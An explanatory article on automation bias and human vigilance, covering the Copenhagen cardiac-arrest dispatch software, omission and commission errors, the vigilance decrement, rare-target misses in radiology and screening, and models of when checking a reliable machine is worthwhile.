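# Automation bias and human attention: what happens when machines watch for emergencies

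## What it means to hand detection to a machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of searching and judging for themselves. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline cockpits. It can arise wherever a machine watches for a rare and serious event that a person is still responsible for noticing, such as an engine fault, a tumour on a scan, a fall on a hospital ward or signs of suicide risk. An automated monitor is any system that watches for such an event and signals a person, from a cockpit warning to an AI that reads scans. People who work with an automated monitor may pay less attention and, in time, become less able to recognise the event themselves.

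Nurses and paramedics answer calls to Copenhagen's emergency line, and fewer than one call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says before talking the caller through chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested software from the Danish company Corti on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 for cardiac arrests. Dispatchers had recognised 665 of the arrests at the time, after a median of 54 seconds. The software recognised 772, after a median of 44 seconds, but it also raised about 2,900 false alarms, compared with about 1,350 from the dispatchers.

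The software turns the audio into text and passes the text to a classifier, which gives a result without explaining it, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) later tested it on live calls in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Every second, the program recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, a warning could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the warnings, which did not significantly raise the share of arrests they recognised.

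### The steps of detection

Noticing an emergency takes several steps. Looking means gathering evidence, which on an emergency call means asking whether the patient is conscious and breathing. Recognising means working out what the evidence means, which is often the hard part. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists the caller's emotional state and agonal breathing among the known obstacles. Agonal breathing is gasping that can continue after the heart has stopped, and a caller may report it as breathing. Deciding means judging whether the evidence is strong enough to treat the call as a cardiac arrest. Acting means sending the ambulance and starting the instructions.

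In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation in general into much the same steps: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. They pointed out that designers can automate each step to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Automated monitors differ mainly in which steps they take, and this determines what is left for a person to notice when the machine misses something.

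| Arrangement | Example | What the machine takes over | What a machine's miss leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A program forwards only suspicious scans to a radiologist | Looking and recognising, for every scan it holds back | No person sees the scan |
| Marking | A program draws a box around a suspicious spot | Part of the looking | The radiologist has the whole image, with no box where it matters |
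| Raising an alarm | The Copenhagen software | A second attempt at recognising, and the decision when to interrupt | The dispatcher has heard everything, and gets no warning |
| Acting alone | An implanted defibrillator delivers a shock | All four steps | Nobody responds, unless a bystander happens to notice |

As designed, the Copenhagen system takes very little away from the dispatcher, who still hears the whole call. The software depends on the dispatcher for its evidence, because it analyses the conversation but cannot ask questions. Among the arrests that the software recognised, Blomberg and colleagues found that the odds of the dispatcher also recognising the arrest were 3.8 times as high when the dispatcher had brought up whether the patient was conscious. This is only a correlation (dispatchers may ask because they already suspect something), but it suggests that actively looking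 for signs of an arrest matters a great deal. A dispatcher who gets into the habit of waiting for the software's warning has handed over both the search for signs and the recognition of the arrest, although nobody designed the system that way.

### From the control room to AI

The argument that people supervise machines poorly is older than the term automation bias. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can, Bainbridge observed, and leave the operator to check that the automatic system works and to take over when it does not. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the plant needs an automatic alarm to do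 the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work acceptably for a long time will not watch it closely. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task when the computer weighs more variables than any person could, and does so faster. The operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

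*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument and reports no new experiment. Its half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, and some monitoring is busier than that. A Copenhagen dispatcher handles calls all day, though only about one in 118 is a cardiac arrest. Still, a review three decades later, *The ironies of automation*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

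The term automation bias came out of work at NASA's Ames Research Center, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use flight computers. It appears in the full title of a 1996 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Their study of pilots in computerised cockpits, *Automation Bias*, defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and thinking. The term spread to medicine as hospitals acquired their own decision aids. It is also used in AI policy, where *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, connects it with harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths. Automated monitors are now spreading beyond the control room and the cockpit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* mentions wearable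 devices and smart speakers as possible detectors of cardiac arrest.

### Omission, commission and complacency

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the automated monitor did not signal it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong signal or recommendation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with both. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

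The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Failing to respond to a gauge in its red zone during one of these events counted as an omission error, and students with the aid averaged 2.44 of these errors out of six. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Following that instruction counted as a commission error, and the students averaged 3.92 out of six.

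When a machine gives no alert and a person misses the event, the miss is not always an omission error in this sense, because the person might have missed it anyway. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed 253 cardiac arrests in 2014 without an automated monitor. To show that the lack of an alert caused the miss, a study has to compare people with and without the monitor on the same events. Skitka made this comparison and found that students without the aid missed an average of only 0.18 of the six events on which it would have given no alert.

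Automation complacency means checking an automated monitor less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A person may be complacent for years without consequences if the machine happens not to fail when nobody is checking it. Automation bias can occur even when there is no lapse in checking. For example, a pilot may read the gauge, see that it contradicts the computer, and follow the computer anyway.

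Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Mosier and Skitka counted both omission and commission errors as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tied automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, so that an omission error becomes a sign of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats the two as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both. They do overlap, since checking too little can lead to an omission error. Separate terms for how often people check and whose judgement they follow are still useful, because checking more often will not help someone who sees evidence against the machine and defers to it anyway.

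### How to measure detection

Any yes-or-no detection task has four possible outcomes. When the event is present, the observer either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). When the event is absent, the observer either reports it (a false alarm) or does not (a correct rejection). The Copenhagen calls divide as follows, with rounded figures for the calls that were not arrests.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
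|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 772 | 146 | about 2,900 | about 104,800 |
| Dispatchers | 665 | 253 | about 1,350 | about 106,300 |

Three proportions follow from these counts:

- Hit rate: H = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- False-alarm rate: F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)
- Positive predictive value: PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Medical papers call the hit rate sensitivity, and report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The software had a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, compared with 72.4% and 1.2% for the dispatchers.

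The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real, and it was 20.9% for the software and 33.0% for the dispatchers. The software's PPV was low despite a false-alarm rate of only 2.7% because PPV also depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the event is present. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for prevalence, PPV = Hp ÷ [Hp + F(1 − p)]. In Copenhagen p was 0.8%, so there were enough ordinary calls for the false alarms to outnumber the arrests the software detected. If one call in ten had been an arrest, about 78% of the software's alarms would have been real, with the same hit and false-alarm rates.

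The hit rate alone cannot show who is better at telling an arrest from a faint, because an observer who reported an arrest on every call would have a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out for practical use in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, splits performance into discriminability and a response criterion. In this model, each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, and the observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. Cases with the event yield more evidence on average than cases without it, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the point where the two curves cross.

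- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. For the software's hit rate, z(84.1%) is 1.00, and for its false-alarm rate, z(2.7%) is −1.93. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell events from non-events at all. The value of c is positive for a cautious observer, who leans towards no, and negative for a liberal one, who leans towards yes.

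The software's published rates give a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.46, and the dispatchers' rates give 2.85 and 0.83. The two were therefore almost equally good at telling arrests from other calls, and the software found more arrests mostly because it had a lower threshold for flagging a call. With a threshold strict enough to match the dispatchers' false-alarm rate, it would have caught about 75% of the arrests instead of 84%. Even the small difference in d′ is uncertain, because the dispatchers' d′ could be about 0.09 higher or lower within the confidence interval for their hit rate, and the difference is only 0.08.

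These figures depend on the assumption that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is often doubtful and that testing it requires graded ratings from the observer, not yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which can easily happen in a small experiment, so researchers move such rates slightly away from these limits before calculating.

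Distinguishing d′ from c matters in practice because problems with each have different remedies. Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently, and differing criteria later turned out to be part of the reason. The resulting advice was to go through all the images with a liberal criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a conservative one. This didn't require radiologists to see any better.

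### Looking less, detecting less, doing worse

People often conflate three questions when they argue about automation. The first is whether people look less when a machine is also watching. The second is whether they detect less themselves, particularly when the machine fails. The third is whether person and machine together do worse than the person would alone. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

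In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid detected far fewer of the six events on which it was silent than students without it. Yet they gave more correct responses over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on what the twelve events are. The totals count every event equally, which suits an experiment with coloured gauges but would suit an aircraft much less well.

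Skitka took the missed events as evidence that the students with the aid were less vigilant. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded button presses, not where anyone looked. A student might have glanced at the gauge and waited for the aid to confirm the reading. The students with the aid also did no better at the joystick task, though they might be expected to if they had shifted their attention to it. To find out whether people look less, a study has to track their eyes or count how often they call up the raw information.

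In the Copenhagen recordings, the software caught 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, but it missed 10 that they caught. If the dispatchers had stopped listening for arrests and relied on the software alone, they would have caught 107 more arrests overall and raised more than twice as many false alarms as they did.

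## How well people watch for rare events without a machine

An automated monitor can only reduce the attention people already pay, and they miss a good deal without one. Copenhagen's dispatchers, working unaided, missed 28% of cardiac arrests. Research on unaided watching began during the Second World War, when British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. The crews were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why.

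Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to notice when it made a double jump. This happened about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, and each watch lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that.

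Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in many other tasks. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, says the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from this research is therefore rather generous, since most of the decline has happened by then.

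### What changes during a watch

A fall in hits can come from poorer discriminability (a lower d′) or a stricter criterion (a higher c). Suppose someone begins a watch with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since z(90%) is 1.282 and z(10%) is −1.282, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. An hour later, the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The z values are now 0.524 and −2.054, which give a d′ of 2.58 and a c of about 0.76. The observer now misses 30% of events instead of 10%, with no loss of discriminability.

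In 10,000 cases that include 100 events, the stricter criterion misses 20 more events but raises 792 fewer false alarms. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

The observer may also stop attending for part of the watch. If the person with the 90% and 10% rates looked away for a third of the time and reported nothing meanwhile, the rates would drop to 60% and 6.7%. The formulas would then give a d′ of 1.75 and a c of 0.62. That would look like poorer discrimination and greater caution, although the person's discrimination and caution had not changed while they were watching.

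Researchers have argued for sixty years about which of these changes produces the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the dispute to 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion and another team, using a version of the clock test, found a drop in d′. Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the rest. Hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both slow and fast rates, but d′ fell only for the louder tone at the fast rate.

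A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies by See and colleagues then found losses of d′ in a much wider range of tasks. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of these losses could be artefacts. In an easy task, people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can lower only the hits, and the calculated d′ drops even if discriminability stays the same. Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs to tempt people into false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the targets and these lures, the criterion still shifted but d′ no longer fell.

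Other researchers disputed that argument, and Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to reject losses of d′ altogether. But more recent evidence favours caution and lapses as explanations. One team measured how detection varied with signal strength, which allowed it to separate lapses from increased caution and loss of discriminability, and found all three. When researchers applied the same method to a much larger dataset, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of discriminability. The difference matters when designing a remedy, because a sound that brings a daydreamer back to the screen may not make a cautious observer more willing to report a faint blip.

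### Exhaustion or boredom

Two kinds of theory try to explain why people become cautious or stop attending. According to resource theories, watching is hard work, and a long watch uses up limited mental resources faster than the observer can restore them. Underload theories hold that the task demands too little, so the mind drifts to other things. Resource theories therefore predict that a harder task should make the decline steeper, while underload theories predict that a somewhat harder task should help.

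The effect of pace supports the depletion explanation. People detect fewer events when the non-events around them come faster, even when the proportion of events stays the same. They also do worse when the timing is irregular, which keeps them from resting briefly between items. The National Academies review also describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which several hundred practice trials made detection nearly automatic, and the decline disappeared. This result fits the idea that effort is the problem, though practice may change other things too.

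The effect of complexity is less clear. In one experiment, the performance of people watching three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout.

Some of Mackworth's results are hard to explain with a simple theory of depletion. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or information about how well the observer was doing could reduce or remove the decline. A break would restore a depleted supply, but it is harder to see how a telephone call would. Yet urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the decline is not just a lack of effort that people can correct when told to.

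In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) use evidence from aviation to support the underload explanation. They cite a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler interrupted pilots during the approach to landing to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots reported more unrelated thoughts at higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system, even though they could have used the free time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues argue that theories that treat watching as demanding work do not explain this. The study is closer to supervising a machine than a clock test is, but a pilot whose mind wanders does not necessarily miss a failure.

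Both accounts are probably right, but about different jobs. An operator in a quiet control room is in a similar situation to the pilots, while an inspector checking a fast stream of similar items is more like the people in the pace experiments. Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single theory will cover everything. General arousal also matters, since caffeine reduces the decline in vigilance in both rats and jumping spiders.

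### The prevalence effect

A radiologist's task differs from Mackworth's in that the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast and gives the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening as three or four cases per 1,000 women. Unlimited time does not protect readers against missing rare targets, at least in the laboratory.

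Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used an artificial version of baggage screening. Twelve observers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Each observer searched 2,000 displays at the lower prevalence, so only about 20 of those displays contained a tool.

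Hasty key presses may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) pointed out that people who answer "absent" almost every time get into a rhythm and sometimes press that key before they can stop themselves. When their observers could correct their last response, they caught many of the misses. In later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, the effect persisted despite attempts to remove these hasty responses.

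Searchers who rarely find anything also give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each bag as threats become rarer. Rarity affects both how readily a searcher calls an object a threat and when they stop searching. A person who stops early may miss an obvious knife without judging whether it is a threat.

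The average effect is large. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′. The true figure is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most professionals don't get immediate feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate the shift at work.

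### Do professionals miss rare targets too?

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and the most direct test in a clinic is consistent with that. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months to keep the prevalence of cancer at about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

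The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer, though it seems unlikely that they tried harder there than for their own patients. The published rates give a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. At work, the readers may therefore have been worse at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, as well as more reluctant to call a case abnormal, but 100 cases are too few to be sure.

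Not every study of medical images has found the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, experts and novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in airport security officers and in drivers looking for road hazards. On balance, experts do not seem to be immune, though it is uncertain how much the effect adds to misses in ordinary practice.

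People are more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, notes that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. The players were not professional screeners, but radiologists also look for some targets that are much rarer than others.

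### Looking at something without noticing it

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something conspicuous while busy with a task that does not call for it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which researchers at the Harvard Visual Attention Lab demonstrated it in radiologists. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small bright spots that may be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images.

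Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. Eye tracking can therefore show that a person has stopped checking a gauge or a scan, but it cannot prove that someone looking in the right place has noticed what is there.

The 83% figure does not measure how often radiologists overlook disease, because a gorilla is not a medical finding and they had good reason to ignore large dark shapes while looking for small bright ones. However, *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reports that some later studies used unexpected findings that did matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. The danger is greatest for problems that observers were not asked to look for, and a machine that directs attention to one kind of abnormality could increase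 it.

### What cueing can offer a tired observer

A machine that marks possible targets seems likely to help with several of these weaknesses. A mark can regain the observer's attention and make it harder to end a search too early. Marking also makes targets more common among marked objects and rarer among unmarked ones. Suppose that 1% of objects are targets, and that the machine marks 90% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. One in 12 marked objects is then a target, which should make the observer more willing to report one. But only about one in 900 unmarked objects is a target. If the prevalence effect carries over to unmarked objects, the observer will be least likely to find the targets that the machine misses.

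The US Navy has tested automatic target cues on people who had been awake all night. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 36 trained military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions over about 24 hours. In three sessions, a program drew dashed circles around possible targets, though it missed some targets and raised some false alarms. The session without cues was at either 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, while the participants were still fresh.

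The cues made no measurable difference to alert participants, who found 79.4% of the main targets with them and 78.7% without. With cues, they still found 78.3% at 7 a.m. the next day, when they described themselves as very sleepy. There was no night session without cues, so the cues' effect overnight is unknown. The same team had previously found that trained operators kept up their performance overnight unaided. Smith and colleagues think that expertise and practice are a more likely explanation for the steady hit rate than the cues.

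The participants rejected about a fifth of the correct cues and accepted about a quarter of the false ones, and these proportions did not change reliably as the participants tired. Their trust in the program fell overnight, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although it worked as it had the day before. They also became more confident in their own false alarms. In real missions, the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise a suspected threat.

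## Why people check a reliable machine less often

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had skipped the checklist for confirming that the wing flaps and slats were extended, and the automated monitor that should have warned them before take-off did not work. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) treats the accident as partly a case of automation complacency. That may be right, but a crew can skip a checklist for other reasons. Researchers have to make an automated monitor fail on purpose to find out whether having one makes people check less.

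### The 1993 experiments

An early study found little sign of complacency. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an aid that advised them about possible collisions. The aid failed twice in two hours. People responded slowly to the early failure but faster to the late one, when they should have been most complacent.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried a longer and busier task because they suspected that the earlier experiment had been too short and had given participants too little else to do. In aviation incident reports, complacency tended to appear when pilots had several jobs besides watching the automation.

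Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the program missed. The program handled a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

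After about 20 minutes, people using a program with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. When watching the systems was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the program's reliability made no difference. In 1997, the same researchers moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen to test whether people had missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. People using the program with constant reliability still did poorly.

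The program that counted as highly reliable missed one malfunction in eight, which would be very poor for a real cockpit warning. The less reliable program missed almost half, yet the people using it did about as badly as those using the more reliable one, so a good record is unlikely to have made them less careful. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. However, a later experiment found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job manually. The effect of having other work to do is therefore better established than the effect of reliability.

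### How attention moves away

In the model that Parasuraman and Manzey set out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a person's readiness to leave a machine unwatched depends on their workload, their experience of how reliable and consistent the machine has been, and their own disposition, such as a general trust in technology. This readiness may make no difference when the person has attention to spare. But when manual tasks compete for attention, the person tends to favor them and looks at the machine's part of the job less often, or looks without taking much in.

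When a person skips a check, the machine usually handles the next event properly, and the person has saved some effort without any harm. Each time this happens, the person becomes slightly more likely to skip the next check. A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect, because it lowers trust and gives a reason to check.

People who judge a machine by the failures they notice can't distinguish missed failures from an absence of failures. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance in each case of making an error without flagging it. A person who checks 100 cases perfectly has a 37% chance of finding no errors. A person who checks only 20 of them has an 82% chance of finding none, and may take this as a reason to check even fewer.

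The same thing happens without automation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss in 2015 in which railway workers near Doncaster walked along a track while trains were still running. They had done so earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be fine after lunch.

If the model is right, experience should not protect experts from complacency, because a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has had more reinforcement than a student with two. The 2010 review found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. This fits the model, since practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that it is reliable. Training that includes failures might do better, which is one reason researchers have tried varying a machine's reliability as a remedy.

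Evidence from pilots is broadly consistent with this. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which people could give a simple classification task to an automated system. When the system began to fail, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout. Gawron also reports an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem with pilots' awareness of their situation. Pilots failed to monitor most often because another task distracted them, and less often because they relied too much on automation.

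### When looking less makes sense

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. An operator with many instruments cannot watch them all, so the best strategy is to look most often at the ones most likely to need attention and rarely at a very reliable one. Even an operator who follows this strategy perfectly will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss does not prove carelessness. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki say that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

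A simple rule shows when checking is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the machine has missed an event in a given case, g the chance that checking would catch it, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and k the cost of checking. Checking pays when

p × g × L > k

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 70% of the machine's misses, and each miss caught saves 500 minutes of work. If the machine misses an event in one of every 100 cases, a check saves 0.01 × 0.7 × 500 = 3.5 minutes on average, so it is worth the minute it takes. If the machine misses an event in one of every 1,000 cases, a check saves only 0.35 minutes on average, and the minute is better spent on something else. Checking breaks even when the machine misses an event in one of every 350 cases.

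When the event is rare, p is low even for a mediocre machine, because there are few events to miss. The value of g may be low too, because the events that a machine misses are often hard for people to detect as well. In the Copenhagen recordings, the software missed 146 cardiac arrests among the roughly 105,000 calls on which it was silent, so p was about one in 720. The dispatchers had recognised only 10 of those 146, so g was about 7%, far below their hit rate for arrests overall. Listening for an arrest when the software is silent would therefore catch one arrest in about every 10,500 calls. If it took an extra ten seconds of attention per call, catching each arrest would take about 29 hours of dispatchers' time. Most people would consider that worthwhile for a chance to save a life, but they might not if the aim were to find a misplaced invoice.

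People also have to decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who reviews drafts written by AI and takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. An error takes up ten minutes if the worker finds and fixes it, and 600 minutes if the worker misses it. In this model, checking saves time on average only when more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that point, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong, and less than one minute when one in 100 is.

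In this model, if the AI really has improved, a worker who cuts their checking from 12 minutes to under one will send out the same share of drafts with an error as before, even though they might look complacent. If the error rate was still one in ten but the worker believed it was one in 100, they would save about 12 minutes per draft at first but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors came to light. If they overestimated the error rate by the same factor, they would lose only seven minutes. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.85%, a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find them all correct, and few people keep checking that long before they relax.

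Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects AI reviewers, which may not behave as people do. When the prompt gave an error rate one-tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

A busy person has good reason to check less than an idle one. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer should start checking when the risk of error reaches a threshold. That threshold rises in proportion to the value of the reviewer's time, and a backlog makes that time more valuable. This offers another explanation for the single-task result from 1993. A person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by checking, so checking is worthwhile however reliable the machine is. Worse detection under heavier workload is usually the main evidence for complacency, but one would also expect it from a person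 using limited attention well.

### What a study has to measure

To call someone complacent, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than they should have. They need to record the checks and know how often the machine fails and how likely a check is to reveal a failure. Participants must be told these figures or have enough time to learn them, because it would be unfair to blame them for not knowing. Researchers also have to decide how serious it is to miss an event and how serious it is to neglect the other tasks. Only then can they work out the best rate of checking and compare it with what people did.

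Counting missed failures, as the 1993 experiments did, is not enough to show complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and compared it with data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than other participants did, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it less efficient.

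Reliability made no difference to the best strategy, even though p is part of the rule, possibly because the automation in these experiments failed so often. If automation that misses one malfunction in eight is already worth checking at every opportunity, automation that misses almost half cannot be worth checking more often.

The results for people with variable automation are harder to explain as a sensible division of attention. Their program missed about 28% of malfunctions on average, more than the better constant program and fewer than the worse one. They had the same other jobs to do, yet they caught more failures than either constant group. This suggests that the constant groups could have caught more than they did. A defender of Moray and Inagaki could reply that a machine whose performance keeps changing is less predictable, so it makes sense to watch it more closely. Settling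 this would require knowing how often each group looked and how much the extra looking worsened their tracking and fuel management.

### Are some people more complacent than others?

In the early 1990s, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency. Most of its questions are about trust in technology, such as whether a person feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

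In a 2001 experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students took this complacency questionnaire and then supervised an automated system while doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand. Those with high scores did worse at supervising the system, but they also did worse at tracking, which is puzzling if complacent people shift their attention from the machine to their manual work. The students' complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and fairly strongly (0.60) with a measure of proneness to boredom. The complacency questionnaire may partly measure general inattentiveness.

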